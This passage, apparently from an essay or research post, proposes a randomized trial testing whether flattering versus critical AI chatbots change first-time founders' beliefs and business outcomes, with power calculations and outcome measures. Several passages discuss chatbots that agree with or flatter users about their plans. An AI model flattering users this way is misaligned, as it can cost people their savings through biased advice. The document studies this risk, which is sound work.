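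Younger founders also depend on AI more. In the same survey, 71 percent of Generation Z founders used it to launch their businesses, compared with 42 percent of baby boomers, and they were five times as likely to think they wouldn't have started without it. But only 3 percent of all owners thought this.

If a first-time founder is about to put her savings into a leased venue and has discussed it mostly with an agreeable chatbot, the chance that AI advice makes her worse off is probably closer to 50 percent than 25, though this estimate is again a judgment. An experienced tradesman who asks AI for a list of competitors before buying a second-hand van probably benefits.

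### The missing trial

Two registered experiments come close to testing the effect directly. Just (2025), in *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners*, planned to have about 800 people with relevant expertise and 150 business students each assess one idea with a plain, supportive, critical or balanced chatbot. The experiment measures ratings and confidence, so participants don't have to spend anything. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, registered a trial with real founders on an eight-week programme. The trial varies how much the founders learn about AI and how strongly the programme encourages them to use it, but not how frank the AI is.

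A better trial would combine the two. It would recruit people who have a specific idea, expect to decide within six months and haven't signed anything. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- an ordinary chatbot
- the same chatbot with instructions to support the founder's leaning
- the same chatbot with instructions to look for reasons to stop
- no AI adviser

All four groups should get the same AI tools for writing, design and bookkeeping. The ordinary chatbot should be a free one, because people who haven't yet started a business are more common among free users. By OpenAI's count, they make up 33 percent of business users on ChatGPT's free plan and 19 percent on its most expensive plan.

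Assigning people to the flattering group raises an ethical problem because the advice might cost them their savings. To limit that risk, the researchers could make the chatbot no more flattering than the most flattering product on the market. The more sycophantic version in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was well beyond any of the 102 models they compared it with, so a chatbot like that would be riskier and less informative. An independent board should also be able to stop the trial early.

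Before and after the advice, each founder would estimate the chance that she will open, the chance that she will get her money back, and the chance that a typical business like hers would recover its investment. Every three months for two years, the researchers would ask how much she had spent, whether she had opened or closed, what the business had earned, and whom else she had consulted. Answers to the last question would show how much human criticism AI replaces. The researchers would need to follow people who never open just as carefully, because avoided losses are part of the result.

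Keeping people in the trial for two years is feasible. Bailey and colleagues paid each startup $1,000 upfront and could reclaim it if the startup didn't complete the surveys. About 80 percent of the surviving startups still answered after 24 months.

### How many founders it needs

Suppose 20 percent of founders in one group open a business and the researchers want to detect a rise to 23 percent in another. They accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real one, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The number of people in each group is

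n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and 0.842 to the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.23,

n = 7.85 × (0.1600 + 0.1771) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940

Four groups need 11,760 people. If a fifth of them stop responding, the trial has to recruit 14,700.

The researchers also can't prevent the fourth group from using ChatGPT at home. If 40 percent of that group do so and respond like the people given an ordinary chatbot, a true difference of 3 points would appear as only 1.8 points, and detecting it would take about 8,000 people per group. Comparing the flattering chatbot with the critical one avoids most of this problem and is probably the most likely to show a 3-point difference.

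Even without that problem, a trial of this size could easily miss the effect of ordinary AI. In the scenario where waste rises, the net increase in entry among people who ask is 2.3 points, and detecting it would take about 4,950 people per group. In the middle scenario, the increase is 0.4 points, and detecting it would take about 158,000 per group.

Belief shifts are much easier to detect. If founders' estimates of their chances have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and their answers just before and after the advice have a correlation of 0.8, about 2,260 people per group would be enough to detect a shift of one point. The trial could therefore measure the belief shift, which is the least certain quantity in the forecast, even if its results on entry were inconclusive.

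### Why counting entrants isn't enough

If entry were 20 percent with the critical chatbot and 23 percent with the flattering one, the second group would contain about 88 more businesses. If the founders of those businesses each had a 24 percent chance of success, the critical chatbot would have discouraged good ventures, and the flattering one would have made its group $1.8 million better off. If the chance were 14 percent, flattery would have cost the group $2.6 million, even though the number of entrants would be the same. Entry could also be identical in the two groups while one chatbot encouraged better plans than the other.

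Entry can be a poor measure of business outcomes. In the GATE trial of business training, Fairlie and colleagues found a short-lived rise in business ownership but no effect on sales or earnings, according to Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials.

If the study compared what each group earned after costs, luck would obscure the difference. In this model, a person either loses $100,000, gains $400,000 or never starts a business. If 20 percent start and 30 percent of those succeed, the standard deviation of the result is about $104,000 per person. In the scenario where waste rises, the loss is only about $660 for each person who asks. Detecting that in the founders' accounts would take nearly 390,000 people per group.

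A more practical method is to have independent judges estimate each plan's chance of success before the founder talks to any chatbot. With roughly 2,400 businesses opening across the four groups, the researchers could check after two years how often plans with each rating had succeeded, and correct the judges' estimates. They could then calculate the expected profit or loss of the businesses that opened in each group, without the result depending on which cafés were lucky. Some businesses need more than two years to earn back their costs, so the researchers would have to estimate the value of those still trading. But if most of the flattering chatbot's extra businesses came from plans with a corrected chance of success below 20 percent, that would be direct evidence of waste.
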